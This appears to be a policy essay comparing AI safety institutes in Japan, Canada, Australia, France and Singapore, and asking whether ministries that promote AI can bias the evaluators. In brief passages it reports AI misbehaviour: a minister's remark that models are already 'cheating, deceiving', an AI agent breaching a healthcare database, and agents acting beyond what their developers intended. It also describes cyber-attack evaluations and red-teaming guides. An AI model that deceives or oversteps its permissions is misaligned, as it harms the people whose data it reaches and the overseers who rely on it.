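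The best-documented examples of collusion are precautions that NISA failed to require, not secret deals. *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'*, from World Nuclear News, reports that NISA never instructed TEPCO to prepare for severe flooding and told all nuclear operators that they didn't need to plan for a station blackout, in which a plant loses its outside power and its backup generators together. When this happened at Fukushima, the procedures for releasing pressure and running the emergency cooling by hand turned out to be incomplete. The commission also found that NISA had a "negative attitude" to learning from foreign regulators. It thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had copied requirements introduced by its American counterpart, which had been separate from nuclear promotion since 1975.

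The regulators and TEPCO also knew that a tsunami could flood the plant's backup power supply, according to WSWS (2012), a socialist site unsympathetic to power companies. The commission described their relationship as regulatory capture.

METI's double role was probably part of the problem, but it can't be all of it. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which was in the Cabinet Office, not METI, was supposed to check NISA's work, and it didn't make the companies prepare for a blackout either.

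The Diet passed the law to replace NISA in June 2012, before the commission reported. In September the government abolished both safety bodies and gave their work to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The law also restricted the new regulator's staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, since officials who expect to return to METI have a reason not to displease it.

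### A small institute with many supervisors

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of an AI safety institute in December 2023, and the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened about six weeks after he announced it, according to *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI* (2026), a Mynavi News interview with Kenji Hiramoto, then its secretary-general. The short timeline helps explain why the government put the institute inside an existing body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA).

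The Japan AI Safety Institute says its host agency, IPA, is under the jurisdiction of both METI and the Digital Agency, which runs the government's own computing. Twelve ministries and agencies now take part in the institute, along with five research and technology bodies. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister, leads their council, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's director oversees its projects. METI is therefore only one of twelve members in the policy discussions, but it is one of the two departments that oversee IPA.

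The director, Akiko Murakami, spent most of her earlier career at IBM Japan. She is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings, so she presumably divides her time. This second job is less awkward than one at an AI developer would be, although Sompo has an interest in how Japan treats companies that use AI.

*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, the Japanese Cabinet Office's April 2026 draft plan for strengthening the institute, listed 31 staff, including people who also worked elsewhere. Britain's institute had about 200. The plan gave the Japanese institute's budget as ¥380 million from a 2024 supplementary budget, or about $2.5 million at the plan's exchange rate. That is a quarter of what the American center gets in a year.

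According to the plan, the institute couldn't build its own evaluation tools or test models. It was supposed to lead the national laboratories' work on AI safety but only used what they produced. It had paid companies such as NEC to build a tool that checks AI systems for harmful output, then published the tool under its own name. It hadn't looked for backdoors in AI systems or tested whether they steer people's opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of people and money, which had left the institute writing guides for companies. Governments rarely criticize their own institutes this harshly, but the Cabinet Office was arguing for a bigger institute and was considering taking a share in running it.

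A supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion, about $59 million, to strengthen the institute. That is nearly six times the American center's annual appropriation, but it isn't an annual sum, and some of it will pay a national laboratory to study the safety of robots that work alongside people.

Adding staff will take longer. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in December 2025 that the institute should aim for 200 people, like Britain's. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, it would have 60 in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028. The roadmap gives no date for reaching 200. The governing party asked for the institute to be allowed to pay experts more than civil servants earn. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists limits on civil service pay as one reason hiring is difficult.

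To help the institute grow quickly, the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend it about 13 officials for one or two years each. They will bring knowledge of health care, finance and defence that computer scientists wouldn't have. But they will return to ministries that may have views on the institute's findings, and the plan doesn't restrict their return as the nuclear regulator's rules do. The risk that they will favour their home ministries is smaller than it was at NISA because they come from many ministries, some of which have no AI industry to promote.

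Takaichi made the AI minister, Kimi Onoda, and the METI minister, Ryosei Akazawa, jointly responsible for expanding the institute. In the same instructions, she told Akazawa to have a Japanese general-purpose model developed for robots and other machines. Akazawa is therefore responsible both for strengthening the evaluator and for producing a model it might have to criticize. Adnkronos' *Japan Eyes 1.5-Fold Rise in Industry Min. FY 2026 Budget* (2025) reported plans to spend ¥1,239 billion in fiscal 2026 on developing AI and semiconductors in Japan, about 140 times the institute's supplementary funding.

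### A law to promote AI

The Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology came fully into force on 1 September 2025. Article 1 describes AI as a foundation for Japan's economic development and says the law's purpose is to improve people's lives and help the economy develop soundly. The government must write guidelines on the proper use of AI (Article 13), study the risks of AI and cases in which it has infringed people's rights (Article 16), and adopt a national plan (Article 18). Companies are expected to cooperate, but the law has no penalties.

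The institute's role in this comes mainly from the plan. According to slides published by J-AISI, the institute is meant to test AI models against the guidelines, the government to use the results in its Article 16 studies, and ministries then to revise their guidance. If a recruitment program kept rejecting women, the institute could help officials work out why, and the officials could advise the company to fix it, but this law would not let them fine the company. They would have to rely on other laws, such as those on equal treatment at work.

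The Cabinet Office lists discrimination in hiring among the subjects of the institute's Article 16 work, along with deepfakes, copyright and discrimination in education. The institute's definition of AI safety also includes fairness and privacy. Britain's institute dropped bias in 2025, so Japan's, which has close ties to an industry ministry, now has the broader scope on this subject. How hard it will press companies about discrimination is unclear. Unlike a general guide to fairness, a report that a particular recruitment program discriminates would cost its vendor sales.

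The national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025, called for doubling the institute's staff immediately and properly testing AI models. The cabinet revised it in July 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos had shown how good models were getting at finding security flaws. According to Jiji Press in *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*, the new version calls for making the institute much more capable by working with foreign governments and AI developers. It also calls for Japan to develop its own AI and depend less on particular countries and companies. Under a June draft, reported in Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력*, the institute would test models' cyber abilities, and the government would use the results to press software companies to fix their products.

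The Cabinet Office's April plan also defined the institute's purpose as having the information and technology needed for trustworthy AI and making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The three missions under that purpose are to spread good AI products, to make Japan's AI industry more competitive through international standards, and to prevent AI from endangering lives, property or national security. The institute adopted this wording, which appears in Murakami's May presentation, *AISIの活動紹介* (2026).

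Japan's AI safety body has a mandate for both safety and promotion, and two of its three missions are about promoting AI. Promotion is a goal of the whole government, not only of the industry ministry (METI). The plan for this mandate came from the Cabinet Office's AI policy office, and the phrase about making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI comes from the national plan.

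### Guides for companies

The institute's first publication compared Japan's AI guidelines for business with the American risk management framework, so that a company following one could see how far it met the other. Hiramoto told Mynavi News that coordinating evaluation methods early would make it easier for Japanese suppliers to do business abroad and for Japanese customers to use foreign products.

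J-AISI then published two guides. One, last updated in July 2026, lists what to check when judging whether an AI system is safe. The other explains red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and includes detailed procedures and a sample report from a trial. In September 2025 the institute released free software that turns the guides into tests. It has also written guides to handling AI incidents, managing data and appointing a chief AI officer.

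Companies help with much of J-AISI's work. More than 30 organizations take part in working groups on robots, health care, data quality and certification, and about ten companies discussed improvements to the testing software. J-AISI and METI also jointly run the study group that updates the business guidelines, J-AISI's most widely applicable document.

None of these publications gives a company bad news about its own product. But they can still go wrong by leaving something out, as NISA did when it told the power companies not to plan for a blackout. A company that reads a guide that doesn't mention a danger may reasonably conclude that it doesn't need to prepare for it. The Cabinet Office's roadmap lists deepfakes, copyright infringement and help with chemical and biological weapons among the things the institute should evaluate, but not loss of control. The list is open-ended, so the institute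 could decide to add it.

The institute has also joined international tests, including one on evaluating models in different languages. Its annual report for fiscal 2025 lists no separate evaluation of a named model.

Japan combined access to American models with efforts to attract investment, much as Britain's technology department had combined testing and investment. On 29 October 2025 J-AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic to share information about evaluations and develop tools and benchmarks together. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Takaichi. According to the Cabinet Office, she thanked the company for cooperating with the institute and said she hoped it would invest more in Japan.

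### The first reports on named models

In October 2026 the institute began publishing tests of named models. The first, on 2 October, compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The institute concluded that, when it ran the tests, advanced ability to write attack code had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 seven weeks before publication, so the conclusion was already out of date.

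The institute tested GLM-5.3 and published the results on 30 October. The Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the work in detail. The institute used ExploitBench, the test of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that the American center had used in July. A model gets up to 16 points for each flaw, depending on the stage it reaches.

In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, much less than the older GLM-5.2. Staff checked the logs and found that the model had never called the tool that grades its code in 32 of the 41 tasks, so it may have written working attacks and got no credit for them. They changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, ran both GLM models again, and got very different scores.

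| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks reaching the top stage | Tasks reaching the middle stage or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

If the institute had published the first result as its finding, it would have told Japanese companies that a dangerous model was nearly harmless. Instead, it disclosed the failed run in its public report.

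The corrected scores look about right. GLM-5.2's 3.37 points are 21% of the maximum, the same percentage the American center published for that model in July. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai reported about 8.7 points and the American center about 9.8. But the American center took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese evaluators made only one.

J-AISI cautioned that it had tested the JavaScript engine without the other protections in a real browser, so an attack that worked in the test wouldn't necessarily take over someone's computer. The flaws were public, so the model might have seen solutions during training. J-AISI also warned, with good reason after its own first run, that a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because attackers can change the tools and instructions.

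The second half of the report suggests how companies could use such results to decide which security flaws to fix first. J-AISI acknowledged that it hadn't tested whether the method helps.

The findings on the named model are adverse, at least for anyone worried about attackers. The model, which anyone can download, did better at writing attack code than a leading American one, and running it on all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679. J-AISI published the report even though it contradicted what the institute had said four weeks before.

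The report was still easy for METI to accept. The model was Chinese, the institute didn't need Z.ai's permission to test it, and Japanese companies could use the results to protect themselves. Anthropic's model was included for comparison, as American models are in the American center's reports on Chinese ones, and a lower hacking score would not have embarrassed the company. None of the institute's known reports on named models is about a Japanese developer.

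### METI's influence and the other explanations

METI can influence the institute because it shares supervision of the host agency, works with the institute on the business guidelines, and passes on some of the Cabinet Office's money. A Cabinet Office summary of one project funded this way, for safety guides, tools and benchmarks, lists more private investment in AI as the expected result. But there is no public account of METI changing a guide, delaying a report or forbidding a test.

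The shortage of staff and money explains the institute's early output better than METI's oversight does. For two years, J-AISI wrote guides and didn't test models by itself. Then it got ¥8.8 billion and a plan for more staff, and within a year it was publishing scores for named models. By July 2026 its six teams had become three, one of them for evaluation and research. METI oversaw the host agency both before and after the funding, so if the ministry had been the main obstacle, the money alone shouldn't have made much difference. But the Mythos model also changed the politics that spring by making cyber tests urgent, so the funding may explain only part of the change.

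Involving many ministries should make it harder for METI to get its way alone, since the defence ministry and the police have little reason to protect software sales. But J-AISI's annual report describes the institute as a "virtual organization" whose many partners have different rules for handling information, and says its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. A seven-week delay is long for an open-weight model that attackers can already use.

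Giving other ministries a seat does not guarantee that anyone will object, either. The Nuclear Safety Commission was outside METI and still left the blackout assumption in place. The twelve ministries answer to a cabinet that wants Japan to be the easiest place to develop AI, and the reluctance to commit to rules extends beyond METI. In November 2026 Japan declined to sign the closing document of a meeting on AI security that France hosted. According to El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*, the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said that no particular approach should be prejudged at this stage.

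Because Japan's AI law is light, companies also have less need for METI's influence. NISA had the power to order TEPCO to prepare for floods and didn't use it. J-AISI can't order anyone to do anything, so a company can refuse a test without lobbying a minister. The Cabinet Office's plan leaves room for change, since it says the institute should give technical help with writing binding as well as voluntary rules if they are needed. If the Diet made tests compulsory, Japanese companies would have much more reason to care who supervised the testers.

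The governing party has proposed making the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor of the institute, with steady funding from the Cabinet Office and METI. This would require a change in the law, and in July 2026 the institute still listed only METI and the Digital Agency as supervising its host. The proposal would weaken METI's control of the budget but give more control to the Cabinet Office, which wrote the institute's pro-growth purpose.

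## Canada, Australia, France and Singapore

Canada and Australia each put their AI evaluator inside an industry department. France linked four existing bodies, which a security office and an economic office steer jointly. This is a simpler version of Japan's twelve-ministry arrangement. Singapore gave the job to a university research centre. Ministers set up all four without passing a law.

These institutes have published much less than the British and American ones, and no minister is known to have suppressed one of their reports. Most of the evidence therefore concerns who pays for the research, who picks the topics and who decides what is published.

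### Canada

François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute on 12 November 2024 within his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gave its budget as C$50 million over five years, part of a C$2.4 billion package to help researchers and businesses develop and adopt AI. That averages C$10 million a year, which is less than the American center's US$10 million.

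The department does little of the research itself. It has an office for policy and foreign partners, and it funds research through two streams. One goes through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a not-for-profit that funds Canadian and foreign scientists. The other goes through the National Research Council, a federal research agency, which carries out projects the government chooses.

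Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recorded an agreement to pay CIFAR $27 million between November 2024 and March 2029, more than half of the institute's original budget. The funding programme's stated purpose is to support innovation in emerging technologies, including their commercialisation and adoption. This seems to be standard wording for the department's grants rather than a sign that the safety grant is meant to help sell AI. The results the department expects from CIFAR concern knowledge, training and help for policy makers.

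In 2024 the government said the department's office would oversee the research agenda. A research council also guides CIFAR's stream. Its members are scientists and representatives of CIFAR, the National Research Council and Canada's three national AI institutes, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). The council started from the international scientific report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity.

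Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a later briefing for the minister, describes the office's role more narrowly, as "policy coordination and international engagement". The wording may be loose, but if it is accurate, the department has less say over the research than it first claimed.

Outside scientists can narrow an agenda too. In February 2025 the CIFAR programme's co-directors said it would start with known and emerging risks, not the possibility that a far more intelligent AI might threaten human survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the growth ministry, had a broader view of the dangers, at least on paper. Its page *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* lists systems that may "hinder human oversight" among the risks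 that concern the institute.

In June 2025 the institute announced ten projects of $100,000 each. iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* lists one by Bengio on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, and others on detecting foreign interference and on stopping models from memorizing private data. In July the institute signed a $1 million partnership with its British counterpart on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The institute has thus taken up research relevant to distant risks, despite its co-directors' early caution about them.

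By then, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026), Canada was among the countries that had begun to concentrate on AI's economic benefits after President Trump returned to office. The wording of the briefing for Evan Solomon, the AI minister, is a small sign of this. The 2024 launch release said that advances in AI underscored "both the promise and the risks". His briefing said they underscored the promise, "but also that its power can surface questions about risk and safety."

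This was a change of emphasis. The Logic reported that Champagne had also justified the institute as a way to build trust, which would encourage adoption and raise productivity. There is little sign of the change in the research. In November 2025 the CIFAR programme started two longer projects, one on fake material in the justice system and the other on AI models that treat speakers of minority dialects unfairly. Britain's institute had dropped bias as a research topic nine months earlier.

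The weak point of Canada's institute is testing. Its mandate has included testing models since the beginning, but at the launch a senior official told The Logic that the government hadn't decided which risks to check for, or whether to test systems before release. Since then the National Research Council has begun 13 projects on subjects such as deepfake detection, robots, AI agents and benchmarks. The institute has contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to a joint exercise led by Singapore and Britain, and published some joint results at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

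It also signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, to work together on safety research and testing. Cohere would be an obvious place to look for a ministry's influence, since the department that houses the institute would like the company to succeed. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, dismissed estimates of the risk of human extinction as a "gut vibe check" on stage with Solomon in September 2026. The institute's official page and Solomon's briefing mention no evaluation of a Cohere model.

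The institute published its first blog post in July 2026, twenty months after the launch. The post argued for selective disclosure but didn't say who settles disagreements between the institute and its minister about which details are too dangerous to publish.

None of the official documents gives researchers a right to publish. University scientists normally publish their grant-funded work, and their careers depend on publishing, so the department would probably need a clause in the CIFAR agreement to stop them. The public register has only a summary of that agreement. Scientists at the National Research Council are in a weaker position because they work for the government on projects it picked.

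According to CityNews, the institute received $50 million in the 2026 national AI strategy. This may be new money or a repeat of the original promise, which was also $50 million. On the day Gomez spoke in September, Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit. That is up to six times the institute's original budget. LawZero is trying to build a safer kind of AI and does not test other developers' systems.

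On 3 December Solomon gave the institute another $2 million, this time for research on cyber defence. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent* that he announced it days after an apparent attack on a federal export-control system exposed about 125,000 documents. The sum is small, but the minister tied it to one subject, and research councils have less influence over the agenda when new money is already assigned.

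### Australia

Australia has the simplest design of the four. In November 2025, Tim Ayres, the minister for industry, innovation and science, and Andrew Charlton, his assistant minister for technology, announced an institute to evaluate new AI abilities, share what it learned and support action on risks. Right after describing this role, their statement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, discusses the investment, productivity and higher living standards that AI could bring.

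Ayres told an interviewer that the institute would be "in the heart of government here in Canberra, working in my department", according to a transcript published by the Australian Government. When the interviewer asked how much it would cost and how many people it would employ, he said the government would have more to say about funding in its usual budget announcements.

The same department has a National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt AI and whose work is closely linked to the institute's. techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance* reported that the institute would work with the centre on technical assessments, and publish research for industry, academics and the public. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Australia forms new institute to strengthen AI safety* added that businesses would get guidance on AI's opportunities, risks and safety through existing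 channels, including the centre.

This makes practical sense because a shop owner considering an AI booking system is more likely to look at a site about using AI than at one about its dangers, so she may see a warning there that she would otherwise miss. The drawback is that people whose job is to increase adoption would help decide how prominent the warning is. They could put it on the front page or under a link at the bottom without changing the institute's findings.

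At the launch the government also said it would enable the institute to ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law. iTnews' *Labor bets on agency to monitor AI companies* described the institute as an industry watchdog, but noted that the government hadn't explained what the role involved. *Australia launches AI Safety Institute and releases National AI Plan*, by the law firm Gadens, went further, saying the government designed the institute to oversee the deployment and regulation of AI.

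Australia's AI Safety Institute now describes a more modest role. Its *About us* page lists three goals: to test new models and applications, to help regulators and agencies respond to risks and harms, and to shape how AI is developed and governed "in Australia's interests". The second goal leaves enforcement to others, as Britain's institute does. That division of labour seems sensible to me, though companies that expected a watchdog in November 2025 have less to worry about. According to Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*, the institute was also meant to advise on where laws might need updating, which could matter more in the long run than an undefined compliance role.

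*Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) is a briefing that asked ministers to note the department's plans by 8 December 2025. The department later released it under freedom of information law, removing passages under an exemption for internal deliberations. In other papers released in July 2026, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) told ministers that early versions of the institute's monitoring of risks and harms and its work with other countries were in place, but that the rest had to wait for computer systems and recruitment.

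Testing models takes equipment and people, so the institute could watch and consult before it could evaluate much. Japan's institute also started without the means to test models. The shortage of equipment and people is enough to explain the limited early testing, whatever the department's attitude to AI companies, although it does control both purchasing and hiring.

Australia's institute is new, so it has drawn on expertise from abroad. It signed an agreement with Britain's institute for joint research and staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. Australia also has a memorandum on AI safety with Canada. In July 2025, before Australia had an institute, the two countries led the international network's research agenda on AI-generated content.

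In July 2026 Charlton told a forum at the University of Sydney that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". He called the institute "a national testing capability". Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, welcomed his remarks as the most detailed public account so far of what the institute would do, but wanted more ambition. Charlton spoke about this alarming behaviour even though he is also one of the ministers responsible for increasing the use of AI.

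The government promised that the institute would publish research. It hasn't said who approves the publications, and staff in a minister's department can't normally publish against the department's wishes. In September 2026 Australians learned from their prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that an OpenAI agent had breached a healthcare database in June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. The prime minister would probably announce an incident that serious in any country, but the announcement leaves open what the institute knew in the three months before.

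### France

Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI, announced the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, days before Paris hosted an international AI summit. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes its mission as bringing together the main national bodies that already specialized in the field. There are four of them:

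- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency.
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science.
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing.
- PEReN, a government unit that gives technical help to digital regulators.

INESIA has no legal personality, so its four members employ the staff and sign the contracts. According to InDiplomacy, two offices steer it: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE).

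The two offices have different jobs. The Direction générale des Entreprises' *Rapport d'activité 2025* discusses defending French industrial interests, favouring European suppliers and making France less dependent on foreign digital technology. The security secretariat coordinates defence against threats to the state. It also has direct authority over ANSSI, one of the institute's members, because the government attached the agency to it by decree in 2009, according to a hearing at the Assemblée nationale. The secretariat therefore helps steer the institute and, through ANSSI, runs part of the testing.

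French ministers have presented INESIA much as other governments have presented their own institutes. Chappaz said it would help people use AI "in confidence". *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* ("Making France an AI power", 2025), a government press pack from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, describes the institute as a way to create trust and calls it a first in Europe. Britain had opened its institute more than a year earlier, so the claim is true only if Europe means the European Union.

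INESIA took about a year to publish its plan for 2026 and 2027. The table lists the main subjects of the plan's eleven projects, based on LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA*.

| Area | Planned work | Named leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Support for regulators | Testing tools for at least 16 national regulators; quarterly updates on the EU's AI Act; ways to check detectors of AI-generated content; security tests for AI products | DGE for the updates; ANSSI and PEReN for the detectors; ANSSI for the security tests |
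| Systemic risks | Independent evidence on the gravest risks; evaluation of AI agents; France's part in the international network | Not given |
| Performance and reliability | Open competitions on particular testing tasks | Not given |
| Shared work | Following new research; annual scientific meetings; software and hardware for tests; rankings of models and agents | Not given |

The first area sets France apart from the other three countries. The AI Act is binding law, and France had to name authorities to enforce it. If an INESIA tool shows that a product breaks the rules, a regulator can act on the result. Testers in Canada or Australia must rely on existing laws, which may not cover what they find.

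The enterprise directorate, which defends French industry, is named for only one task in that area, holding the quarterly meetings. The security agency leads the product tests, which involve attacking the industry's software to see whether it breaks. The directorate still has more than a little influence, since it helps steer all eleven projects.

In the second area, the members want an alternative to AI companies' own assessments. LeMagIT writes that for the most serious dangers, such as cyber attacks and chemical or biological weapons, people generally have to rely on what developers report. This is slightly overstated, because the British and American evaluators have published some of their own tests, but it is more accurate for weapons, where evaluators keep most details secret.

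The rankings will be the most revealing part of the plan, if INESIA publishes them. A government ranking that placed models from Mistral, a prominent French AI developer, well below American or Chinese ones on safety would embarrass a directorate that exists to defend French companies. The institute could avoid the problem by ranking only certain kinds of model, or by choosing tests on which all the models do well. LeMagIT notes that INESIA set no public dates for its most important results, so it will be hard to tell whether a missing ranking has been delayed or abandoned.

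INESIA's funding is difficult to trace because it comes through other bodies. According to LNE (2025), the institute has support from France 2030, a national investment plan for industry and technology. Its members also have their own budgets, which can shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. A document published by the Sénat describes an €8 million cut in 2025 that affected ANSSI and the service that monitors foreign interference online. This cut to a security budget shows that having a security office as a parent does not guarantee funding.

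In October 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) describes it as Inria's own programme. An advantage of a federation is that a member with its own scientists and funds could continue work on a subject even if the two steering offices lost interest in it. If the government dissolved INESIA, it would still have ANSSI, Inria and the measurement laboratory, which has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems.

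The members also have different publishing habits. Inria's researchers write papers as a normal part of their jobs. ANSSI publishes advice, but as a security agency it can have good reasons to keep an attack method secret. The plan includes a commitment to open-source tools and test data, which helps outsiders check the work. It doesn't cover what happens when one member wants to publish a finding and another member or a steering office objects.

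### Singapore

Singapore turned a research centre into an AI safety institute. In June 2022 the government announced S$50 million for a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The money came from the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that develops and regulates the digital sector. According to EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*, the centre was to lead research on technologies such as privacy protection and to develop local talent and businesses.

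IMDA designated the Digital Trust Centre as Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to the centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre's S$50 million in funding began in October 2022 and covers all of its work, so it can't be compared directly with Canada's budget. The figure doesn't show how much is spent on testing AI.

The Digital Trust Centre's purpose is partly commercial. Its *About Us* says the centre aims to "enable industry digitalisation" and to make Singapore a trusted hub in the digital economy. IMDA, the institute's partner in government, describes itself in similar terms in *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*. It says it fosters growth "in concert with progressive regulations", which combines growth and regulation in one mandate.

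In most countries, the ministry wants to promote the industry that its evaluator tests, but Singapore's government also wants to promote the companies that do the testing. In May 2026, the AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, announced a scheme to accredit companies that look for weaknesses in other firms' AI products. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that the scheme charges no fees and had attracted interest from the accountancy firms Ernst & Young and PwC, as well as from specialist companies.

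That makes the two duties easier to combine. Accreditation is only valuable if customers trust it, so a government that wants to sell testing services has a reason to make the tests strict. Alex Leung, who co-founded one of the testing companies, told the newspaper that many testers only run public question sets or generic jailbreak prompts, which isn't enough. Accreditation could drive out that kind of work. The private testers still depend on their clients, though, and a client that dislikes a strict tester can hire another.

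The institute also helps write guidance. In October 2026 IMDA launched a kit for testing AI agents that checks which tools an agent used, what information it saw and whether it stayed within its permissions. The kit drew on the institute's testing work and on consultations with more than 20 companies, according to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel among them. Consulting companies that run agents makes sense because they know where agents fail, but it also lets them help decide which failures the kit looks for.

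Microsoft has a closer relationship with IMDA. In June 2026 the two signed a memorandum on safety research, benchmarks and information sharing. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* reported that under the memorandum, IMDA, the institute and Microsoft will write a white paper on how governments and operators of essential services should get access to frontier models. Microsoft is therefore helping to draft policy for a market in which it develops and sells models.

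Singapore's most awkward relationship is with Anthropic, because the country's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is one of the company's main financial backers. GIC first invested in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to The Straits Times. On 14 October 2026 Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and announced a memorandum with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The company promised technical exchanges to evaluate its models for safety, and the agreement also covers "responsible adoption".

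GIC manages state reserves and has no role in AI testing. There is no sign that it has tried to influence the institute. But a government that owns part of a company can lose money when its testers report a serious flaw in that company's product. That gives it a more direct financial interest than an industry ministry has in the success of its industry.

Singapore's government has criticised AI companies in public. Twelve days before the Anthropic announcement, Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said that developers' safeguards were important "but insufficient", because malicious users could turn to models that anyone can download. She also said that an AI agent could do things its developer never intended, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*. Her examples didn't name a company, which made the criticism easier to deliver.

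The Singapore AI Safety Institute's public work is mostly guidance and joint exercises, including the multilingual tests it led with Britain. Its researchers belong to a university centre, and universities generally expect their staff to publish. But on the institute's *About Us* page, the centre says it runs the institute "in partnership with" IMDA, which also funds it. Neither that page nor the centre's own gives the researchers a right to publish findings that IMDA would prefer to keep private.

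### Comparing the three designs

The four countries use three designs. Canada appears twice in the table because its department runs the institute and outside scientists do much of the research.

| Design | Where | Who employs the researchers | Own right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of an industry department | Australia; the central office in Canada | The department | No |
| Joint control by security and economic officials | France | The four members | None through INESIA; Inria's scientists publish as a matter of course |
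| Work placed with outside researchers | Canada's CIFAR stream; Singapore | Mainly universities and research institutes | Customary, but not promised in the public documents |

If a government researcher in Australia found that a local company's chatbot would coach users through a bank fraud, her report would go up through the industry department. Her managers could send it to a regulator, which might be the quickest way to protect people. They could also decide that the public didn't need to know. Officials and ministers would make that choice, and they can choose to publish. Britain's institute was in the same position until July 2026, as a directorate of the technology department, and it published regularly.

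One advantage of a department is that journalists and researchers can request its papers under freedom of information law, which is how the Australian briefings became public. A grant to a university or charity may leave fewer government records to request. Officials can still withhold internal deliberations, as the gaps in the Australian papers show, and those would include any argument about whether to publish an awkward finding.

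In France, the researcher might work for Inria or ANSSI, and at least two senior offices would have an interest in her findings. The enterprise directorate might worry about the company, while the security secretariat would probably worry more about the fraud. Involving both should stop either from choosing only the tests it likes, but it does much less to protect publication. The enterprise directorate could want the report kept quiet to spare the company, and the security secretariat could want the same to avoid teaching fraudsters.

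Adding a security office to an evaluator's governance corrects one bias but may introduce another, and the American experience is a reason for caution. CAISI published for a year and a half under the Commerce Department before security officials asked it to stop. A better reason for joint control is that it makes some risks harder to ignore, such as attacks on public services, which an industry department might leave to others.

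In Canada, a researcher with a CIFAR grant could submit a paper to a journal, and the industry minister couldn't order her to withdraw it, because her employer would be a university. The pressure would come later and more quietly, through the next round of grants or a change in which topics qualify. The department's agreement with CIFAR expires in March 2029, so a researcher who wants it renewed has a reason to be tactful.

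Singapore's researchers are closer to the government than Canada's. One agency appointed the university, helped pay for the centre, designated it as the institute and works with it on guidance. In Canada, CIFAR and its research council stand between the department and the scientists. I expect this separation to matter more than whether the laboratory is on a campus.

Whoever funds them, outside researchers can test open-weight models freely but need the developer's consent to test an unreleased closed one. Companies usually deal with governments instead, as Anthropic did when it signed with Singapore's digital ministry. A developer that gives researchers access can make confidentiality a condition. Academics are therefore freer to publish on models that are already public than on the unreleased ones that most need an independent test.

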